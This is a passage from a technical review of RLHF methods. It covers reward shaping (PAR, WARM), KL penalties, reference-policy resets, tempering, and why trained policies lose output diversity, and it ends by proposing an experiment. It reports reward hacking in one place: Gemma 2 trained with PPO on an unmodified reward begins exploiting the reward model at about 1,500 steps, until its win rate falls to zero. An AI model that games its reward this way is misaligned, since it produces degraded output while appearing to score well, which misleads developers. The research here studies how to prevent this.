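| Unmodified reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the mean | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| L2 penalty in reward-model training | 0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
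| Separate output for length (ODIN) | 0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Averaged weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training on the unmodified reward failed badly. Asked for presentation slides on chips in aerospace, one policy sample responded with meaningless phrases about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". Standardizing rewards by their running mean and standard deviation also failed completely, while rescaling them to their running minimum and maximum came second among the methods compared. At any moment, both methods only subtract one constant from the rewards and divide by another, so their optimal policies differ only in the effective β. If rewards are normally distributed, several thousand of them span about seven standard deviations, so min-max rescaling acts roughly like standardization with a β seven times as large. The running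 statistics also drift during training, which may account for some of the difference.

Clipping bounds the reward and failed anyway. Its window moves with the running mean, so as the policy's scores rise, the ceiling rises too.

The comparison lacks a useful baseline, PPO on the unmodified reward with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The sigmoid shrinks every margin at least fourfold, so a larger β alone must give some of PAR's advantage. Without this baseline, the table can't show how much the sigmoid's shape adds. The shape does seem to add something, because when Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the win rates of min-max rescaling and WARM declined while PAR's stayed high.

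They also checked the reward model's calibration on the policies' own responses, which the earlier tests had not done. The implied probability that a policy's response beats the reference response tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, a margin of only 1.39, but the relationship weakened above that. This is evidence of overconfidence where accuracy matters most for policy training, though the judge was a language model, and training had selected responses that the reward model overrated.

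### Why PAR helps less with GRPO

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the critic. Large rewards increase the variance of the critic's prediction target, which destabilizes the critic and leads to overly aggressive policy updates. They prove that the variance of the target is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, this bound is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A better and simpler argument is that a final reward between 0 and 1 can contribute a variance of at most 0.25.

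They then trained four base models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO and the unmodified reward, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 began reward hacking at about 1,500 steps, and its win rate later fell to zero. Training with PAR remained stable. Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern, but Qwen3-4B did not collapse under either reward.

PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unmodified reward and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, the unmodified reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%. These results fit the critic explanation, but GRPO's normalization could also explain them. If five sampled responses score between 4 and 5 points above the reference, the sigmoid squeezes them into a range of 0.011, but dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes much of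 that compression.

Two of the researchers also judged 200 PPO comparisons. They preferred the PAR policy's response 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that training can continue longer before quality declines. The researchers didn't measure whether each policy's responses to the same prompt became more or less alike.

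### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy, so that the KL penalty discourages departure from a recent version instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues work out what this does to the optimum. If each stage reaches its optimal policy, the first stage multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k stages the policy is proportional to

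π_ref(y) × exp(k r(y)/β).

This is the tilted policy for a KL weight of β/k. With four rain poems, one of which wins 75% of comparisons with each of the others, that poem's share at β = 1 is 50% after one stage, 75% after two, 90% after three and 98.8% after five. Each stage looks conservative relative to its own reference, but the total departure has no limit. Resetting the reference therefore removes whatever protection the KL penalty gave to variety.

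Ackermann and colleagues tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts. In place of human annotators, a large "gold" reward model labelled the training pairs for a smaller reward model and scored the final policies. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they compared resets every 200 steps at β = 0.3 with ordinary training at β = 0.06. By step 1,200, the smaller reward model's scores for the two policies were roughly similar, as the formula predicts (six stages would strictly match β = 0.05). But the policy trained with resets had a much higher gold score.

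None of the constant β values tested performed as well as resetting the reference policy. Lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on, while keeping the original reference, did better than a constant β but not as well as the resets. In theory this schedule and the resets have the same optimum at every stage, so the difference must come from how training approaches it.

Resets produced large gains on summaries for three of the four models. They raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for the smaller Pythia, from 68.5% to 76.4% for the larger one, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a small Qwen 2.5. For a larger Qwen 2.5, the rate fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. On general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty for two of three model sizes.

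### Sharp reward peaks and flat regions

Ackermann and colleagues' explanation involves inflated margins. They assume that similar responses have similar true rewards, so a large margin between two of them must be an error, and they prove a lower bound on how much such errors add to the logistic loss. For example, if the true agreement rate on such pairs is at most 60% but the reward model implies more than 90%, each pair adds at least 2 × (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.18, to the average loss.

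They argue that policies with small gradients tend to be in flat regions of the reward, where such pairs are rare. Late in each stage between resets, both the gradient and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell. They then penalized the size of the gradient directly and removed the KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm, this gave the best win rate at all three model sizes. For the largest model, the win rate was 59.2%, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither penalty.

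The theory assumes continuous actions and a measure of distance between them, which text lacks. A small gradient is ambiguous too, because a policy that has collapsed onto one answer also has a small gradient. With two responses and a margin of m, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the policy's log odds is π(1 − π)m, where π is the preferred response's probability. It falls from 0.25m when π is 0.5 to about 0.01m when π is 0.99. The experiments measured quality and didn't check for collapse.

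### Tempering the reference as well as tilting it

Adjusting β changes how strongly the reward counts, but it can't correct a reference policy that is already too narrow or too spread out. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second setting, α, that raises the reference probabilities to a power. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse), the policy is proportional to

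π_ref(y)^α × exp(r(y)/β).

Adding β(α − 1) log π_ref(y) to each reward in the usual tilted policy gives the formula. An α of 1 leaves the reference unchanged, a smaller α flattens it, and a larger α sharpens it.

In the earlier example of a rare response that 60% of people prefer, the ordinary tilted policy at β = 1 raised the response's share from 10% to 14%. With α = 0.5 the share is 33%, and with α = 0 it is 60%, which matches the human agreement rate. Setting α = 0 would be unsafe for a language model, because the reference is what makes gibberish unlikely. Even at α = 0.5, a string that was a million times less likely than a good poem becomes only a thousand times less likely, and there are far more such strings than good poems.

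Changing the sampling temperature is a special case. Sampling from a tilted policy at temperature 2 takes the square root of every probability, which both halves α and doubles β. Raising the temperature after training is therefore not quite the same as training with a larger β.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice science questions with images, which had at most five options, so exact calculation was possible. They paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward that favored the wrong answer at a chosen rate, and fitted α and the reward's weight on 200 questions with known answers. The fitted policy relied almost entirely on the reward when it was accurate, and more on the reference when it was mediocre. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, the fitted weight became negative, because a reward that is wrong often enough indicates which answers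 to avoid. When α was fixed at 1 and negative weights were forbidden, the weight fell to zero instead.

This method chooses β from evidence about the reward's reliability, and it reduced the harm from a faulty reward. But the fitting procedure maximizes the probability of a correct answer, and Wang and colleagues point out that sometimes no finite weights achieve the maximum. If the combined scores favour the right answer on every question, sharpening the policy always increases that probability. That is fine for questions with one right answer, but for a task like writing a poem, a developer would have to fit the weights to agreement rates instead, or the procedure could drive the policy toward a single response.

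### Tilting sampled responses directly

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies the tilt without training a policy, so its results don't depend on an optimizer or a critic. It samples 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, weights each response in proportion to exp(reward/β), and computes the average gold reward and the KL divergence exactly for that pool. Here too, β is the inverse of the multiplier on the reward.

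The reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, that curve explained 99.1% of the variation under tilting, compared with 79.5% for a plain square root. In a second version, the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so about a third of them disagreed with the gold ranking. The same curve then explained 94.7% of the variation, slightly less than a plain logarithm did.

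Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in average gold reward over the reference policy:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2aM))),

where s is the standard deviation of gold rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and a is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in step with log(aM), so that developers with more preference data move the policy further from the reference.

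The settings were chosen for reward rather than variety, but the loss of variety is easy to calculate. The samples in a pool start with equal weights, so the KL divergence K equals the entropy lost. A divergence of 2 leaves the equivalent of about 1,100 equally likely samples out of 8,192, and a divergence of 5 leaves about 55. Increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 raises log M by 6.2. If K rose by the same amount, the effective number of samples would shrink by a factor of 500, even if the additional data had made the reward model perfectly calibrated.

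## Output diversity in trained policies and rival causes

A policy can produce less diverse outputs after training even if its reward model is perfectly calibrated. The reference policy may already favor a few kinds of output, annotators may really prefer conventional answers, or training may end far from the optimum of its objective. Anyone who attributes low diversity to overconfident margins has to rule out these causes.

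### When diversity falls

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that RLHF with PPO reduced diversity in summaries, both among several answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. The study found no meaningful difference for instruction following. A before-and-after comparison changes the reward, the KL penalty and the training algorithm together, so we can't tell from it how much of the lost diversity came from the size of the margins.

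Karouzos and colleagues (2026) found that some model families lose the most diversity during DPO and others during supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses no preference pairs or reward model, so inflated margins can't explain diversity lost at that stage.

### An uneven reference policy

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that standard RLHF would misrepresent people's preferences even with a perfect reward model. Their goal is preference matching, where the policy produces any two responses in the same proportion as people prefer them. This requires each response's probability to be proportional to exp(reward). At β = 1, the tilted policy achieves this only if the reference is uniform. Suppose the reference makes A 99 times as likely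 as B, but 90% of people prefer B. The tilted policy still makes A 11 times as likely as B. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference almost excludes one response and training can't restore it. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't help, because the penalty still compares the policy with the reference.

To find a penalty that would produce matching, they replace the KL term with an unknown function R of each response's probability and maximize the sum of π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))].

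1. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to every probability is the same, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) is a constant.
2. In a matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives R + πR′ = −log π + a constant.
3. The left side is the derivative of πR. Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants don't affect the optimum, so only the −log π term matters. Its average is the policy's entropy. The matching objective is therefore expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. Xiao and colleagues want this objective only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

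The new objective drops the reference that keeps a language model from writing gibberish. A 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model trained this way had an average perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. One sample from Llama-2-7B repeats the word "thank" over and over. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the KL penalty for text whose probability under the reference falls below a threshold, and applied the entropy bonus only above it.

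They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most two responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.5, and a 100-token response almost never comes close to that, so they presumably applied the threshold to individual tokens. Their proof that the method matches preferences covers whole responses, so it wouldn't carry over to individual tokens.

They trained a reward model on 40% of a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then trained policies with PPO. To measure matching, they took two responses to each prompt and computed each one's share of the pair's probability under the policy. They compared these shares with the reward model's implied preference using KL divergence, averaged over prompts. The table shows results for the standard penalty and the modified one, with a threshold of 0.3 for Llama and 0.5 for OPT. The entropy figures appear to be per-token averages.

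| Model and β | Penalty | Divergence from reward model | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | KL | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 |
| | Modified | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | KL | 1.53 | 131 | 0.92 |
| | Modified | 1.37 | 246 | 0.82 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | KL | 1.17 | 89 | 1.84 |
| | Modified | 0.89 | 241 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | KL | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 |
| | Modified | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 |

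The main improvements are reductions in divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama at β = 1 (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT at β = 0.1 (41%). Neither result is close to a match. Even the lower value, 0.68, is about the divergence of a policy that always chose one of two responses that the reward model scored equally (log 2, or 0.69).

The modified penalty also didn't clearly produce more variety. Although it rewards entropy, entropy per token fell in all four comparisons. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy concentrates on text above the threshold. Responses roughly doubled in length, perhaps because the per-token bonus is never negative and longer responses collect more of it. On Llama at β = 1, entropy per token times average length rose from about 113 to about 201, but a user wouldn't notice extra length as variety.

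Xiao and colleagues varied β but didn't vary the reward model's margins on their own. At the optimum, cutting β from 1 to 0.1 is the same as multiplying every margin by ten. Under the standard KL penalty, this cut lowered Llama's entropy per token from 1.05 to 0.92 and left OPT's almost unchanged. The tilted-policy formula predicts a much larger drop. Training probably stopped well short of the optimum, since the KL divergence from the reference, apparently also measured per token, reached only 0.05 on Llama and 0.02 on OPT.

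In Xiao and colleagues' histograms, the reference policy gave nearly all the probability to one response in most pairs, while the reward model's implied preferences on the same pairs were spread widely between 0 and 1. In this setting, the extreme preferences came from the reference policy and not from inflated margins. They stopped training the reward model early to avoid overfitting, and the result may depend on that. The spread also doesn't show that the implied preferences match human agreement. In an appendix, they accept that reward models typically overfit and suggest that β can then act as a correction.

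However, a lopsided ratio between two strings is weak evidence that a policy lacks variety. Every extra token lowers a response's probability. At an entropy of 1 nat per token, a typical 120-token response is less likely than a typical 100-token response by a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million, even if the policy often writes answers of both lengths. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that differences in length explain the extreme ratios. If so, the histograms mostly measure length, and a policy could fail the matching test badly while giving different users very different answers.

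### Annotators who prefer typical answers

A reward model can also learn real differences in how much annotators like equally good answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), as Skobelev and colleagues summarize it, reports that annotators tend to favour responses that base models make more likely, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that estimated this preference perfectly would still favour conventional answers.

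Even a slight taste for typical text can have a large effect, because it favours the responses that the reference already favours. Suppose annotators' reward for each response includes a term c × log π_ref(y). Among equally good responses, the tilted policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(c log π_ref(y)/β) = π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β).

With c = 0.1, a response that is twice as likely as its rival under the reference policy wins only 51.7% of comparisons, a preference too small for most surveys to detect. But at β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, so the trained policy squares the reference's odds: 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, and 10 to 1 becomes 100 to 1.

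Calibration can't remove concentration caused by a real preference for typical answers, because those margins are correct. Label smoothing would shrink them, but it would shrink every other margin too. The typicality finding is about which answers people choose, so it doesn't show what happens to a policy when margins change. A developer could separate typicality from overconfidence by collecting repeated labels on pairs of equally good answers, one common and one rare. Suppose 52% of people prefer the common answer. If the reward model also implies 52%, it isn't overconfident on that pair, but if it implies 80%, most of the margin comes from overconfidence.

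### Overconfident answers after alignment

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, followed up the 2024 paper by measuring the calibration of the policy itself. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and describe three as trained with DPO and one with RLHF. The models answered multiple-choice questions, mostly with four options. A model's confidence was the probability of its chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. The table gives the expected calibration error on held-out questions, in percent, before and after three attempts to reduce it.

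| Model | After DPO or RLHF | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 19.0 | 2.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 6.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with their correct answers improved calibration and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.0 percentage points. Temperature scaling of the option scores removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error, so that share of the overconfidence behaved like uniform sharpening, while the rest varied from question to question. Label smoothing was applied to the correct option during later fine-tuning rather than to the preference labels, so its weak results are little evidence about smoothing a reward model.

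In their 2025 follow-up, Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, but they use the term for a different mechanism than in their 2024 paper. In the 2024 paper, an uneven reference distorts the policy even when the reward is perfect. In the follow-up, training on a pair raises the chosen response's share of probability above the share of people who prefer it, and this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice options. The second mechanism is much closer to margin inflation.

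The experiments don't test that explanation, because Xiao and colleagues repaired models that other developers had already trained and didn't vary the size of the margins or the number of labels per pair. They chose these models for their poor calibration, and they report that the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated, so the figures don't show how often preference training causes the problem. Overconfidence on questions with one right answer also differs from a loss of variety, because a policy that always gave the right answer would have no variety and no calibration problem.

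### Narrowing with right-or-wrong rewards

The tilted-policy formula predicts that equally rewarded answers keep their reference proportions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this prediction can fail when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as is now standard in training models to reason. Several groups have found that this training makes a single answer more likely to be correct, but sometimes makes it less likely than before training that at least one of many sampled answers is correct.

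At the exact optimum, the odds of a correct answer are the reference odds multiplied by exp(1/β). For 90% of answers to be correct, β must be about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and about 0.46 if it is right half the time. As β approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches the reference with the wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. The filtered model keeps the full range of correct answers.

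A real policy may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman's example has 27 possible sequences, each made of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The nine sequences whose first and last tokens match are correct. He restricts the policy so that its last token can depend only on the middle one. The policy can then be reliably correct only if each middle token it generates follows just one possible first token. He trains this policy by exact gradient ascent at a range of β values.

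| β | Entropy | Where the probability went |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% on 000, the rest over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 97% on 000, 111 and 222 together |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% on 000 |

The reference had an entropy of about 3.1 and was correct 35% of the time. The filtered model had an entropy of about 2.0 and put about 49% of its probability on the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. At small β, the trained policy almost never produced those six sequences.

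The restriction explains only part of the collapse. A policy under this restriction can still write 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions by repeating its first token, and its output will always be correct. This policy earns the same reward as one that always writes 000, but it diverges less from the reference, so its objective value is higher at every β. Gradient ascent must have failed to find it. Dymetman reports a similar failure in an unrestricted policy that could represent the filtered model exactly but still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

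The example also qualifies the rule that a large margin between a good answer and gibberish doesn't affect the choice among good answers. Its only margin is between right and wrong answers, because all correct answers get the same reward. Dymetman kept that margin at 1 and varied β, which is equivalent to varying the margin at a fixed β. An inflated margin between good and bad answers can therefore reduce the variety among good ones when the policy is limited or imperfectly trained. Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and an example with 27 sequences can't show how large the effect is in a language model.

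Dymetman suggests replacing the KL penalty with a measure that rewards covering the filtered model. The restricted policy that covered it best, by one such measure, was correct only about 39% of the time. More variety meant lower accuracy, which few developers would accept for a question with one right answer. He also cites Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), who found the same trade-off between precision and coverage when they trained reasoning models with a range of such measures.

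### Errors from limited data and concentration from the objective

Some narrowness in a model's answers comes from limited data rather than from the objective. Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. They divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it should imitate, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices.

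Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two answers, so two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time. This is their collision probability. Two models trained on different small samples estimate the first answer's share at 50% and 70%. Their estimates average 60%, which is correct, but their collision probabilities are 50% and 58%, which average 54%. Errors that cancel out in the estimates still make the models look narrower on average. Skobelev and colleagues show that the expected gap between the model's collision probability and the human one is the sum of the variance across training runs, the squared bias, and a term that depends on whether the bias favours answers that are already common. Only the last term can be negative. They also prove that the gap can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap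 is at most 0.1.

They tested these predictions with supervised fine-tuning on human data. Four instruction-tuned models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as if they belonged to particular demographic groups. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was close to 1. A little fine-tuning made the fourth model worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

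One study measured how much four models' programs varied in structure on programming problems and compared this with the variety in programs people had submitted. The two Gemma models were less varied than people, and the two Qwen models were more varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four closer to the human level. These results show that a model can recover lost variety, and that instruction tuning doesn't always leave a model less varied than people. The cause of the Gemma models' lower variety remains unclear, and because the study used no reward model, it didn't vary margins.

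The distinction between data and objective is still useful for RLHF. If the target is the distribution of people's preferences, the gap in collision probability between the trained policy and the target splits into the gap from trained policy to optimal policy and the gap from optimal policy to target. More data can shrink only the first. With a 60:40 preference, an even reference and β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses the preferred answer 98.3% of the time. Its collision probability is therefore 97%, compared with the target's 52%, even though the reward margin is exactly right.

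Margin inflation doesn't fit neatly into either part. It begins as a fitting error in the reward model, which more labels per pair would reduce. But policy training keeps the reward model fixed, so the error becomes part of the objective, and longer training only brings the policy closer to the wrong optimum. With the same 60:40 preference at β = 1, a reward model that implies 75:25 raises the optimal policy's collision probability from 52% to 62.5%.

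### The missing experiment

None of these papers changed the margins among good answers and held everything else fixed. A researcher could do this with a single reward model. The first step would be to collect perhaps 20 labels on each of many pairs of acceptable responses and correct the reward model until its margins match the agreement rates. For each prompt, let r̄ be the average reward of the acceptable responses. The researcher would then replace the reward r of every acceptable response with

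r̄ + k(r − r̄),

and leave the rewards of bad responses alone. Setting k = 1 keeps the calibrated margins, k = 4 imitates an overconfident reward model, and k = 0 makes all acceptable responses tie. The average gap between good and bad responses stays the same, which matters because Dymetman's example shows that this gap can narrow a policy too. The prompts should be ones where bad responses score far below good ones, so that a large k doesn't push a good response below a bad one.

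Every run would use the same reference policy, prompts, β, number of training steps and set of random seeds. A β of about 0.5 would work because the predicted effects are large enough to see but small enough that training might reach them. For two equally likely poems with a true agreement rate of 60%, the optimal policy's share for the preferred poem would be as follows.

| k | Preferred poem |
|---|---|
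| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 96% |

The run at k = 0 is the control, because it has no margins among the good answers to inflate. If its policy also narrows, the cause is sampling noise, a limited policy or incomplete optimization. If variety falls steadily as k rises, margin size matters, and comparing the results with the table would show how closely real training follows the formula.

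A second set of runs would retune β for each k until the policy's KL divergence from the reference matches that of the calibrated run. Developers often tune β in a similar way, so any remaining loss of output diversity would be one that ordinary tuning doesn't correct. Repeating the runs with a reference policy that spreads probability more evenly would test the explanation Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024.

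Researchers should measure diversity by the content of responses rather than their exact wording. They could group 20 sampled responses to each prompt by content and estimate the collision probability, which is the chance that two of them fall in the same group. This avoids the length problem that complicates the preference-matching results. Xiao and colleagues ran all their experiments on four A100 GPUs, so a university group could train policies at that scale. The repeated human labels would probably cost more than the training.
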